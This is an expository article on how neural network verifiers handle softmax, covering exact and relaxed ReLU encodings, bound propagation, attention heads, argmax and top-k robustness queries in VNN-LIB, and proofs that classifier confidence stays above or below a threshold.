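# Softmax in neural network verification: at the output and inside attention

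## What softmax computes and what a verifier must prove

Softmax is a function that turns a list of real numbers into a probability distribution. Neural networks that classify inputs commonly end with it, and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also apply it inside every attention layer. Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that proves statements about a trained network for all inputs in some set. The set is usually infinite, so testing could only check a sample of it. Softmax is hard to verify because the most thorough verification tools were developed for networks made of linear pieces, and its exponentials and division are not piecewise linear.

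### Logits, softmax and argmax

A classifier with n classes computes n scores in its last linear layer, one per class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_n. They can take any real value. Softmax maps them to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_n))

Suppose the classes cat, dog and fox have logits 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5. The exponentials are about 2.72, 1.82 and 0.61, which add up to 5.15, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities (0.53, 0.35, 0.12). These are all positive and sum to 1. They have the same order as the logits because the exponential is increasing and all three share one denominator.

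Because of that shared denominator, every probability depends on every logit. Raising the dog's logit from 0.6 to 1.6 lowers the cat's probability from 0.53 to 0.33, even though the cat's logit has not changed. For this reason, the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) class softmax as a global activation function. ReLU, max(x, 0), is local because it acts on each number separately.

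Argmax returns the position of the largest entry, here the cat. The predicted class is the argmax, and the confidence is the probability softmax gives it, here 0.53.

### The verification query

A query consists of a set C of inputs, a network f, and a property P of the network's output. The answer is either a proof that P(f(x)) holds for every x in C or a counterexample, an x in C for which P(f(x)) fails.

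The standard example is an image classifier for handwritten digits. Its input is a greyscale image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and each pixel may change independently by at most 0.1. The resulting set of images is an l-infinity ball of radius 0.1 around the original, which is convenient because it can be written as two linear inequalities per pixel. The property to prove is that the correct digit scores higher than the other nine for every image in the ball. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) resolved this query for every image in a test set. For one digit classifier, it found counterexamples for 4.38% of the images and proved the property for the rest. An attack that only searches for counterexamples cannot prove that none exist.

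Other properties take the same form. Bollig lists fairness (changing a loan applicant's gender must not change the decision) and equivalence (a small network must predict the same class as the large one it replaces).

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, handle all of these with one procedure by reducing the query to a single number. They append a layer that computes by how much the output satisfies the property, for instance the correct class's logit minus a rival's (the logit margin), then minimize that number over C. The property holds if the minimum is positive, and if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

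Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but proofs are harder to check, and the rules of the field's annual competition reflect this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a tool earned 10 points for correctly answering that a property held or was violated, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to produce a valid counterexample.

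### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard. Even for ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time probably grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A complete verifier computes the minimum exactly and, given enough time, always returns a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the minimum, which takes much less computation. If the lower bound is positive, the minimum is too, and the property is proved. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, because there may be a counterexample or the bound may be loose. In practice every run has a time limit, and a complete verifier that reaches it also fails to give an answer. Unlike an incomplete verifier, though, it can settle more cases when given more time, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

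A toy network from Bunel and colleagues illustrates the methods. It has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between −2 and 2, so their sum s lies between −4 and 4. The hidden units are a = max(s, 0) and b = max(−s, 0), and the output is y = −a − b. The task is to prove that y > −5. This is easy to prove by hand because y = −|s|, which has a minimum of −4.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, cannot prove this. It propagates ranges through the network one operation at a time. Here a and b each lie between 0 and 4, and the resulting lower bound on y is −8. This bound is valid but useless, because the calculation ignores the fact that a and b cannot both be large.

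### Encoding a ReLU exactly, or bounding it

Mixed-integer linear programming is optimization with linear constraints in which some variables must take whole-number values. It can express a ReLU without any error. Let y = max(x, 0), where x lies between known bounds l and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, the output is always x, so neither case needs any special treatment. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and Tjeng and colleagues add one binary variable d, equal to 0 or 1, with four inequalities:

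y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y ≤ u·d,  y ≤ x − l·(1 − d)

When d = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ x. Together with y ≥ x, this gives y = x, and y ≥ 0 then restricts this case to nonnegative x. When d = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0 and x cannot be positive. The two cases together are exactly the ReLU. The bounds l and u matter because, as Fang and Serra (2026) warn in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks*, constants that are too large cause numerical trouble and constants that are too small make the encoding wrong.

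If d can take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which solvers handle fast, but the constraints also admit points that are not on the ReLU. The admitted points fill the triangle above y = 0 and y = x and below the line y = u(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the ReLU's values at l and u. This is the simplest case of a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound a nonlinear operation from below and above over a given range. The triangle has two lower edges, so a method that needs a strict pair uses only one lower line. Any lower bound computed from a relaxation is valid for the real network, because the relaxed set contains every behavior of the real one.

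### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Solving a linear program for every query is still slow on large networks. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, which avoids the solver. It works back from the output to the input, replacing every activation with one of its two bounding lines. For a lower bound on the output, it uses the lower line where the activation's weight is positive and the upper line where the weight is negative. The result is a single linear function of the input that lies below the network everywhere in C, and its minimum over an l-infinity ball has a closed formula. On the toy network, a and b both have weight −1, so CROWN uses their upper lines, (s + 4)/2 and (−s + 4)/2. Substituting gives y ≥ −(s + 4)/2 − (−s + 4)/2 = −4, which completes the proof. Interval arithmetic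 missed this bound because it lost the cancellation of s. On a network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN produced a bound in about one minute on one processor core. It needs only two bounding lines for each activation, so it applies to sigmoid and tanh as readily as to ReLU.

When the relaxation is too loose to settle a query, branch-and-bound divides the query into subproblems. The verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates one subproblem where its input is nonnegative and one where it is negative. In each, that ReLU is linear and has no relaxation error. The verifier bounds both subproblems, discards any whose lower bound is positive, and splits the rest further. The method is complete because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and once all of them are split, only linear problems remain. However, when plain CROWN is used for bound propagation, it cannot use a condition imposed at one neuron,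 such as s ≥ 0, to bound another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) fixed this in *Beta-CROWN* by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each split, and found the resulting method up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch-and-bound with linear programs. The tool that grew out of this work, alpha-beta-CROWN, placed first at VNN-COMP 2026.

### Why exponentials and division have no exact encoding

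A mixed-integer linear program cannot represent softmax exactly, however its binary variables are chosen. Fixing those variables leaves a region with flat sides. There are finitely many binary settings and so finitely many such regions, and any curve they reproduce exactly must consist of straight segments. The graph of the exponential, which softmax uses, contains no straight segments.

Lubin, Zadik and Vielma (2016) proved a stronger result in *Mixed-integer convex representability*. Even with unlimited integer values, and with any convex constraints in place of linear ones, the graph of a twice differentiable function has an exact encoding only if the function is linear. Suppose the exponential had such an encoding with k integer variables. Each point on the curve comes with a setting of the k integers, and each setting has one of 2^k patterns of odd and even. Since the curve has infinitely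 many points, two of them must share a pattern, so the average of their settings is also a list of integers. Since the constraints are convex, the midpoint of the two points satisfies them too and must lie on the curve. But the exponential bends upward, so the midpoint of any two of its points lies strictly above it. The same proof rules out 1/y for positive y, and therefore division.

Splitting the input range tightens the linear bounds on exp(x) but never makes them exact, whereas one split makes a ReLU exact. Between 0 and 1, the straight line that bounds exp(x) from above overshoots by up to 0.21. Splitting that range in half reduces the maximum overshoot to 0.04 on the left and 0.07 on the right, and each further halving reduces it roughly fourfold. Branch-and-bound can still prove many properties of networks with exponentials, because a small enough error often suffices, but it is no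 longer guaranteed to finish.

The theory is also less settled. Bollig gives a decision procedure for a logical language that describes ReLU networks. If the networks may also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the problem becomes equivalent to deciding statements about real numbers with an exponential function. Alfred Tarski posed that problem, and nobody knows whether any algorithm solves it. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) gives an argument that comparing two networks' top classes is in NP, but the argument fails when the comparison involves softmax probabilities.

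### One attention head

Inside a transformer, softmax has a different job. The input is a sequence of vectors x_1 to x_n, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image, and an attention head lets each position collect information from the others. It has three fixed matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, and computes for each position a query, a key and a value:

q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_i = W_K x_i,  v_i = W_V x_i

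The attention score of position j for position i is the dot product of query and key, scaled by the square root of the key's length d:

s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Softmax turns the scores of one query into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

p_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + ... + exp(s_in)),  y_i = p_i1 v_1 + ... + p_in v_n

If a query's scores for three positions are 1.0, 0.6 and −0.5, as in the animal example, the output is 0.53 v_1 + 0.35 v_2 + 0.12 v_3.

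For a verifier, the three matrix multiplications are harmless, since the matrices are constants. Three steps are nonlinear:

1. The query-key product. Both factors depend on the input, so the score is quadratic in it. This alone already takes the head outside linear arithmetic, before any exponential appears.
2. The normalization. This is softmax itself, with n exponentials and a division by their sum.
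3. The weight-value product. The weights and the values both vary with the input.

How much this matters depends on what an adversary can change. If only one word can be altered, then in the first layer every score has at least one constant factor except the altered word's score for itself, which is a product of two varying vectors. That layer's output mixes the altered word into every position, so from the second layer on, both vectors in every score can vary.

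*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for this architecture, which handles the products with linear relaxations. Suppose x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) is at least 0, and expanding it gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y. Expanding (x − l_x)(u_y − y) in the same way gives the upper bound xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y. For division, the verifier first bounds 1/y and then treats the quotient as a product. These bounds take little compute to calculate, but they can be loose. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the true product at the center is 0, but the bounds there are −1 and 1, no tighter than the range of xy over the whole region. This looseness can accumulate, because a head adds up many such products and a transformer stacks many heads.

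A verifier must thus handle softmax in two places. At the output, softmax is applied once, after all other computation, and how to handle it depends on whether the property involves probabilities or only which class ranks first. Inside attention, softmax is applied in every head of every layer, and later layers use the resulting weights regardless of the property. The question there is whether softmax can be bounded tightly enough for a proof, or whether it would be better to train the network with a different normalization from the start.

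## Dropping the output softmax when only the predicted class matters

Softmax preserves the order of the logits. If a property depends only on which class ranks first, a verifier can work with the logits and leave out the final softmax, along with its exponentials and division.

### Why the order stays the same

Let z_1 to z_n be the logits for one input, and let S be exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_n). For any two classes i and j,

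p_i − p_j = (exp(z_i) − exp(z_j)) / S

S is a sum of positive numbers, so p_i − p_j has the same sign as its numerator, e^{z_i} − e^{z_j}. The exponential is strictly increasing, so this numerator has the same sign as z_i − z_j. Hence p_i > p_j exactly when z_i > z_j, and two classes have equal probabilities exactly when they have equal logits.

Argmax robustness is the property that the top-scoring class c stays the same for every input in the set C. By the proof above, it holds exactly when every logit margin is positive:

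z_c(x) − z_j(x) > 0 for every x in C and every class j other than c

Dropping the softmax involves no approximation, because any proof or counterexample for the margins also holds for the probabilities, and vice versa. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, define robustness for transformers as requiring the smallest margin over all rival classes to be positive. Most verification research targets the scores before softmax, as Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*.

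Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfident classifiers, divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax. This divides each margin by T without changing its sign, so a proof for the original network also covers the rescaled one. A correction with a different divisor for each class could change the order of the logits, so the verifier would have to include it.

### Removing the layer and bounding the margins

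Many exported classifiers have no final softmax, because training libraries often compute it inside the loss function. If there is one, the user deletes it so that the last linear layer becomes the output. Some tools now do this automatically. The MATLAB function *verifyNetworkRobustness* used to require users to remove a final softmax layer. Since release R2026a, it skips that layer for MATLAB's own networks, which MathWorks says improves verification results. Users who load a model from another framework must still save it without the softmax. Removing the output softmax doesn't affect the softmax in a transformer's attention heads, which stays in the network.

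The next step is to write one linear constraint per rival class, n − 1 in total. It matters how the verifier bounds them. Suppose the last layer computes two logits from one hidden value h between 0 and 2:

z_1 = h + 1,  z_2 = h

If we bound z_1 and z_2 separately, z_1 lies between 1 and 3 and z_2 between 0 and 2. The best lower bound these ranges give on the margin is 1 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove that z_1 is always larger. The actual margin is (h + 1) − h = 1 for every h. As with interval arithmetic on the toy network, the bound is loose because using separate ranges combines values that cannot occur together.

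Keeping the softmax would not help, because a verifier using the separate ranges could conclude only that p_1 is between 0.27 and 0.95, although its true value is always 0.73.

The remedy is to subtract before bounding. If the last layer computes z = Wh + b from a vector h of hidden values, then

z_c − z_j = (W_c − W_j) · h + (b_c − b_j)

where W_c is the row of W for class c. This is itself a linear layer, with one output per rival, so the user can put it in place of the original last layer. In the example its weight is 1 − 1 = 0 and its constant is 1, which gives the exact margin.

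With interval arithmetic, the combined layer never gives a worse bound on the margin than bounding each logit separately. Suppose each hidden value h_k can deviate from its midpoint by at most r_k. Separate bounds lower the margin at the midpoint by the sum of (|W_ck| + |W_jk|) r_k, and the combined layer lowers it by the sum of |W_ck − W_jk| r_k. The second sum is smaller whenever some uncertain hidden value has weights of the same sign for both classes, and otherwise the sums are equal. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) applies the same step during training, where a bound on the margins forms part of the loss. A verifier based on CROWN gets the same benefit by starting its backward pass from the margin instead of from each logit.

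### Writing the query as a search for a counterexample

Most tools read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a file in VNN-LIB, the query language of the annual competition. A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexamples, so the verifier proves the property by showing that no input satisfies the description. The user therefore has to negate the property by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) lists among the language's shortcomings.

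Robustness requires class c to beat every rival, so its negation is that at least one rival ties with c or beats it. For an image of a cat, with outputs Y_0 for cat, Y_1 for dog and Y_2 for fox, the output constraint is:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0)
            (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Mistakenly writing "and" instead of "or" would make the verifier search only for inputs where the dog and fox scores both reach the cat's score. Finding none would not rule out an image that the network classifies as a dog.

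Postovan and Erașcu (2023), in *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, wrote such files for networks that sort traffic signs into 43 classes. One file concerns an image of a class 38 sign with 2,700 color values, each of which may change by up to 10 in either direction. The output constraint joins 42 comparisons with "or", one for each other class. Because they use ≥, a tie counts as a violation. This is cautious, since software usually breaks ties by position in the list. At the 2023 competition, alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples for 39 of the benchmark's 45 queries, so most of its properties are false.

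A user can also run a separate query for each rival class. The tool in *Prophecy* (2025) does this with the Marabou solver and removes a rival from its list once the solver proves that no counterexample exists for it. The number of queries grows linearly with the number of classes, but even a partial result proves that the network cannot confuse the image with certain classes. For a stop sign, it may matter more to rule out a speed limit than a yield sign. A MathWorks function also gives results for each rival. In one example with pixel changes of up to 0.1, it verified only 38 of 500 digit images against all rivals, but a user can still look up which rivals it excluded for each of the 462 unproven images.

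*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of the language, lets users leave the softmax in the file. It adds a declaration that names an intermediate result of the network, so a query can constrain the logits directly. The user can then verify the same file that will be deployed. However, a tool that rejects any file containing softmax would still need a version with the softmax removed.

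### Comparing chosen classes and the top k

Other properties that depend only on order need no softmax either. To prove that the cat always outranks the dog, whatever happens to the fox, a single margin is enough. Even a fixed ratio between two probabilities is linear in the logits, because the sum S cancels:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

"The cat is at least twice as probable as the dog" therefore means that the cat's logit exceeds the dog's by at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Temperature scaling does affect this property, because it changes the required margin.

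ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, is the field's oldest benchmark, and it uses properties about which class a network chooses. Each network scores five actions and advises the one with the lowest score. One property requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) writes this as four comparisons joined by "or", so the score for "clear of conflict" must be higher than at least one of the others. A VNN-LIB file states the negation, which joins four comparisons with "and" because in a counterexample "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any other action.

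Top-k robustness requires the set of the k highest-scoring classes to stay the same, though their order may change. *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Akshay and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with k = 2. Given an image of a 7, a network ranks 7 first and 9 second, but after a small change to the image it ranks 9 first and 7 second. Argmax robustness fails, but top-2 robustness holds for this pair of images.

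The top-k set changes only if some class outside it overtakes some class inside it. The negation of the property that the set stays the same is therefore a disjunction of k(n − k) comparisons, one for each such pair among the n classes. That makes 16 comparisons for ten classes and k = 2, and 4,975 for 1,000 classes and k = 5.

A relaxed version of top-k robustness accepts an input if the top-k set is unchanged for at least one k up to a limit K. A counterexample must then change every top-k set up to K, so the negated property is a conjunction of disjunctions. Most verifiers are built for simpler output constraints, and expanding this one into a disjunction of conjunctions can make it exponentially longer.

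Afzal and colleagues avoid the expansion by appending small ReLU layers to the network. A sum of ReLUs is positive exactly when at least one of its inputs is positive, which expresses "or". Subtracting such a sum from a constant reverses its direction, so the next layer can express "and". The extended network has one output to compare with a constant. A proof for the extended network is valid for the original, but a counterexample may not be, so the user should check it on the original network. On digit classifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN with these layers outperformed Marabou with the constraints written out directly.

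### When the softmax has to stay

Deleting the softmax is wrong if the deployed system does arithmetic on the probabilities before it picks a class. The usual example is an ensemble, a group of networks that classify the same input and average their probabilities. In the following case, two models score one image:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, logits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Model 2, logits | −6 | 1 | 0 |
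| Average logits | −1 | **0.5** | 0 |
| Model 1, probabilities | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Model 2, probabilities | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average probabilities | **0.48** | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The averaged logits choose the dog, but the averaged probabilities choose the cat, because a logit has no lower limit and a probability cannot fall below 0. If model 2's logit for the cat dropped from −6 to −16, the cat's average logit would drop by 5, while its average probability would drop by less than 0.001. A proof about the classifier that averages logits is therefore about a different classifier from the one that averages probabilities.

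The example needs a third class because the two rules always agree when there are two models and two classes. In that case, both rules choose the first class exactly when the two models' margins for it add up to more than 0. With three models, the rules can disagree even when there are only two classes.

Adding probabilities within one network causes a similar problem. Suppose a system reports "vehicle" when car and truck together are more probable than cat. If the logits are 1 for car, 1 for truck and 1.5 for cat, cat ranks first, but car and truck have the larger combined probability. The sum S cancels from this comparison, but the exponentials remain.

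Comparing one class's probability across two inputs also requires the softmax, because each input has its own sum S. If the logits for cat, dog and fox change from (1.0, 0.6, −0.5) to (2, 3, 0), the cat's logit rises by 1 but its probability falls from 0.53 to 0.26. A verifier can still compare the top class on each input without the softmax, because each top class depends only on that input's logits.

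A margin does not determine whether a probability exceeds a threshold. A class whose logit is exactly 1 higher than every other has a probability of 0.73 if there are two classes and 0.23 if there are ten. A margin also does not determine measures of uncertainty computed from the whole distribution, which is why Wei and colleagues bound the softmax itself when they verify the uncertainty estimates of ensembles.

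The last exception comes from rounding, because the order-preservation proof assumes exact arithmetic and computers store numbers with limited precision. If there are only two classes, dog with logit 0 and cat with logit 0.00000001, both exponentials round to 1 in the common 32-bit format, and both probabilities round to 0.5. If the dog comes first in the list, a program that takes the argmax of the probabilities returns the dog, even though the cat's logit is higher. Probabilities can also tie when logits are very low. If the top class has logit 0 and two others have −110 and −120, both of their probabilities round to 0, which can change the top-2 set.

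The deployed program can avoid rounding errors in the softmax by taking the argmax of the logits. Alternatively, the verifier can prove that every logit margin exceeds a small positive threshold instead of 0. A margin of 0.001 makes the top two exponentials differ by about 0.1%, far more than the 32-bit rounding error of roughly one part in ten million. The threshold must also cover rounding in the earlier layers, which can shift the logits.

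Many verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers and so ignore these errors. Roy and colleagues allow this only if the query declares its variables as real, which records that the user accepts the risk. The same problem arose in the 2026 competition when the organizers checked counterexamples. According to Ladner and colleagues, they ran each counterexample through a fixed version of the standard ONNX software. If the outputs met the constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but the result could not overrule another tool's proof.

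## Proving that a probability stays above or below a threshold

Some systems act on a prediction only if its confidence is high enough. A tool that reads medical scans might pass every case below 90% confidence to a doctor, and its maker would want a proof that small changes to a clear scan cannot push the confidence below that limit. The margin over the runner-up cannot settle such a property, because the other rivals count too:

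| Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 2, 0, −10 | 0.88 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 |
| 2, then nine zeros | 0.45 |

The top logit leads the runner-up by 2 in every row.

### From a probability to a condition on the margins

Dividing the numerator and denominator of softmax by exp(z_i) gives

p_i = 1 / (1 + sum over j ≠ i of exp(z_j − z_i))

This is at least t exactly when the denominator is at most 1/t, so p_i ≥ t if and only if

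sum over j ≠ i of exp(z_j − z_i) ≤ (1 − t)/t

The right-hand side limits the rivals' combined contribution. For t = 0.9 the limit is 0.111, and a rival that trails by a margin of 2 contributes 0.135, which exceeds the limit on its own.

The condition is exact, but it still contains exponentials. A verifier for piecewise-linear networks needs linear tests, and there are two simple ones for n classes:

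- If every margin is at least ln((n − 1)t/(1 − t)), each of the n − 1 rivals uses at most an equal share of the budget, so p_i ≥ t. This test is sufficient.
- If any margin is below ln(t/(1 − t)), that rival alone exceeds the budget, so p_i < t. Having every margin at or above this value is therefore necessary.

For ten classes and t = 0.9, the two values are 4.39 and 2.20. If the smallest margin falls between them, the tests don't settle whether the confidence reaches 0.9. The confidence is only 0.5 if all nine rivals have a margin of 2.20, but it is almost 0.99 if one rival has a margin just under 4.39 and the others are far behind, even though the sufficient test still fails. The distance between the two values is ln(n − 1) for any t, so it grows from 2.20 for ten classes to 6.91 for 1,000.

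To prove p_i ≤ t, it is enough to show that, at every input, the logit of class i exceeds the logit of at least one other class by no more than ln(t/(1 − t)).

The budget can be split unequally, since any positive shares that add up to (1 − t)/t give a valid sufficient test. Suppose the dog is the only serious rival of the cat among ten classes. Giving the dog 0.09 of the 0.111 lowers its required margin to 2.41 and raises the margin required for each of the other eight to about 5.94. A verifier can also avoid choosing shares by computing a lower bound on each margin and inserting these bounds into the exact formula, as Wei and colleagues do for their simplest bound. If the dog trails by at least 2.5 and each of the other eight rivals by at least 7, this proves a confidence of 0.918, although the equal-share test fails.

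Inserting separate bounds can underestimate the minimum confidence because the smallest margins may occur at different inputs. Suppose the cat's margins over the dog and the fox always add up to 5, and the margin over the dog ranges from 0 to 4. The separate lower bounds are then 0 and 1, which guarantee a confidence of only 0.42. No input has both margins that low, and the true minimum confidence is 0.50.

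### Two classes need no approximation

With two classes, there is only one rival class, so the two tests coincide. The probability is 1/(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the margin, so the confidence is at least 0.9 exactly when the margin is at least ln 9, about 2.20. A complete verifier for piecewise-linear networks can decide whether the margin meets this bound.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, use this to avoid the harder problem with many classes. They want a classifier to have low confidence on images that belong to none of its classes, called out-of-distribution images, even after an adversary alters them slightly. They train a second network with a single logit g, which estimates the probability q = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) that an image belongs to the task at all. The combined system then gives class i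 the probability

q·p_i + (1 − q)/n

Since p_i cannot exceed 1, this is at most q + (1 − q)/n. If a verifier proves g ≤ −2.20 for every image in a ball, q is at most 0.1, and with ten classes no class can have a probability above 0.19. The proof concerns only the second network, so the main classifier can have any depth. However, the bound does not depend on the main classifier's output. If q can reach 0.6, the bound is only 0.64, even when the main classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1.

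### Why upper limits are easier to prove than lower limits

To prove that p_i never exceeds t, a verifier must find or bound its maximum. To prove that it never falls below t, the verifier needs the minimum. The logarithm shows why these searches differ:

log p_i = −log(sum over j of exp(z_j − z_i))

The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex, so log p_i is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below the straight line between any two of its points. A search that climbs a concave function cannot get stuck at a lower peak. Maximizing log p_i over a polytope (a bounded region with flat sides, such as a linear relaxation produces) is therefore a convex optimization problem, which solvers handle efficiently.

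The minimum of a concave function over a polytope lies at a vertex. There may be exponentially many vertices, and a descending search can stop at the wrong one. The cat example shows this in miniature:

| Margin over dog | Margin over fox | Cat's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.72 |

A climbing search reaches 0.86 from anywhere on this line. A descending search that starts near the last row stops at 0.72 and misses the true minimum of 0.50, so it would be wrong to take 0.72 as proof that the probability stays above 0.7.

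If a verifier has only a separate range for each logit, bounding p_i from below or above is easy. The lowest p_i occurs where z_i is lowest and every other logit is highest, and the highest p_i occurs in the opposite case. Constraints that link the logits make the bounds tight, but they also make them harder to compute.

The logits that a ReLU network can produce form many polytopes, one for each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs. A linear relaxation encloses them all in one larger polytope, so even the exact maximum probability over it may be too high. Branch-and-bound can separate the smaller polytopes. Within each one, proving an upper limit on the probability is a convex problem with no relaxation error, but proving a lower limit still requires a search over vertices.

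Low confidence on out-of-distribution images is easier to prove, since it requires every class's probability to stay below a limit. It is also easier to prove that no misclassification has high confidence. Proving that the correct class stays above 90% is harder. Proving that the confidence stays within ten points of its original value requires both an upper and a lower limit.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, proved upper limits without solving the convex problem. They used interval arithmetic to find an upper bound on the difference between every pair of logits, then inserted these bounds into the softmax formula. Like the separate lower bounds above, this assumes that all of a class's margins peak at the same input. In the cat example, this method would give an upper limit of 0.98, while the true maximum is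 0.86. They compensated by training networks to make the bound small. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the classifier's ten classes, they proved that no class exceeds 22.7% when each pixel value changes by up to 0.01. With ten classes, the highest probability is always at least 10%.

The main measure was the guaranteed AUC. The ordinary AUC is the chance that a random image from the task gets higher confidence than a random out-of-distribution image. The guaranteed version replaces the second image's confidence with the proven upper limit over the whole ball around that image. Networks without the special training scored 0% in every comparison. With house numbers (SVHN) as the task and CIFAR-100 photographs as the out-of-distribution images, full use of the training method raised the guaranteed AUC to 97.3%. Accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training.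 The method did much worse when the two kinds of image looked alike. For handwritten digits against letters, the fully trained network's guaranteed AUC was 3.3%, although an attack reduced the AUC only to 53.8%. Much of that gap may be due to the looseness of the proof method.

### Weighted sums of probabilities

Work on softmax properties of this kind goes back to Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks*. They observed that some mistakes matter more than others: a car's vision system may confuse a dog with a cat, but it should not take a tree for another car. They assigned a cost d_j to each class j and required the expected cost to stay below a limit e:

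sum over j of d_j p_j ≤ e

Multiplying by the softmax denominator removes the division:

sum over j of (d_j − e) exp(z_j) ≤ 0

A confidence threshold is a special case. With a cost of 0 for the correct class, 1 for every other class and e = 1 − t, the inequality requires the correct class to have a probability of at least t.

The verifier then bounds each exponential from above by the straight line between its values at the ends of the logit's range, and from below by the curve itself. To find the worst case, the solver sets each exponential with a positive coefficient to its line and each one with a negative coefficient to its curve. The curve is exact, so the error comes from the classes with positive coefficients. For a logit between 0 and 2, the line gives 4.19 at the midpoint, where the exponential is 2.72. An overestimate of this size can prevent the verifier from proving a true property.

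Qin and colleagues tested this on a robustly trained ten-class photo classifier, with mistakes penalized according to how far apart the two labels are in the WordNet dictionary. They compared the share of test images with a proof to the share for which an attack found no counterexample. The true share of images that satisfy the property lies between the two. For pixel changes of up to 6/255, the difference was under 0.9 percentage points, so the relaxation missed very few images that satisfy the property.

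A second property, which was harder to prove, requires that a system that reads two handwritten digits and adds them have an expected error of at most 1. The difference was under 1.5 points for changes of up to 2/255 but about 13 points at 6/255. Qin and colleagues suspect that the cause is the product of two softmax probabilities, one per digit, which loosens the relaxation.

### Combining confidence conditions

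Afzal and colleagues built a small specification language in which a user can compare any class's confidence with a constant, write linear inequalities on the logits, and join these conditions with "and" and "or". Three properties show its range:

- *Relaxed robustness* allows misclassifications whose confidence is below a threshold. In one example, a network recognized a horse with 86% confidence, and a small perturbation changed the answer to deer with 24%. With the threshold at 80%, the verifier proved that every misclassification near the original image had low confidence.
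- *Strong robustness* requires the class to stay the same and its confidence to stay above a floor. A ship that falls from 96% to 22% violates it with a floor of 30%, even though the network still answers "ship".
- *Smoothness* limits how far the original class's confidence may move in either direction.

The tool replaces each confidence condition with a sufficient margin test, then appends the same kind of ReLU layers as for top-k robustness. Proofs stay valid, but the margin tests can produce false counterexamples. With ten classes, a search for misclassifications above 80% confidence may return one with only 31%, and at a threshold of 60% it may return one with 14%. The user can detect this by computing the softmax at the reported input, but the property then remains undecided. For strong robustness with a floor of 40%, the test can reject an image whose confidence never drops below 85%.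 Afzal and colleagues report seeing no false counterexamples from their encoding in practice.

They ran 8,870 queries on networks of up to 138 million parameters, mostly with alpha-beta-CROWN. As they raised the threshold for relaxed robustness, the tool proved more properties of digit and photo classifiers. These looser properties also took less computation. On the digit networks, no query timed out at thresholds above 80%.

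For traffic signs, by contrast, the tool found counterexamples for 42 of 45 queries and timed out on the other 3. These counts did not change even at a threshold of 98%. In one case, changing each color value by up to 5/255 made the network classify an 80 km/h speed limit sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence. A system that passes low-confidence predictions to a human would not catch that error.

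On the largest network, which classifies photographs into 1,000 classes, the tool proved plain robustness for 6 of 18 queries, found a counterexample for one and timed out on 11. With a confidence threshold of 90% or 95%, it proved the query that had the counterexample. The 11 queries that had timed out did so at every threshold, so allowing low-confidence mistakes did not make this network much easier to verify.

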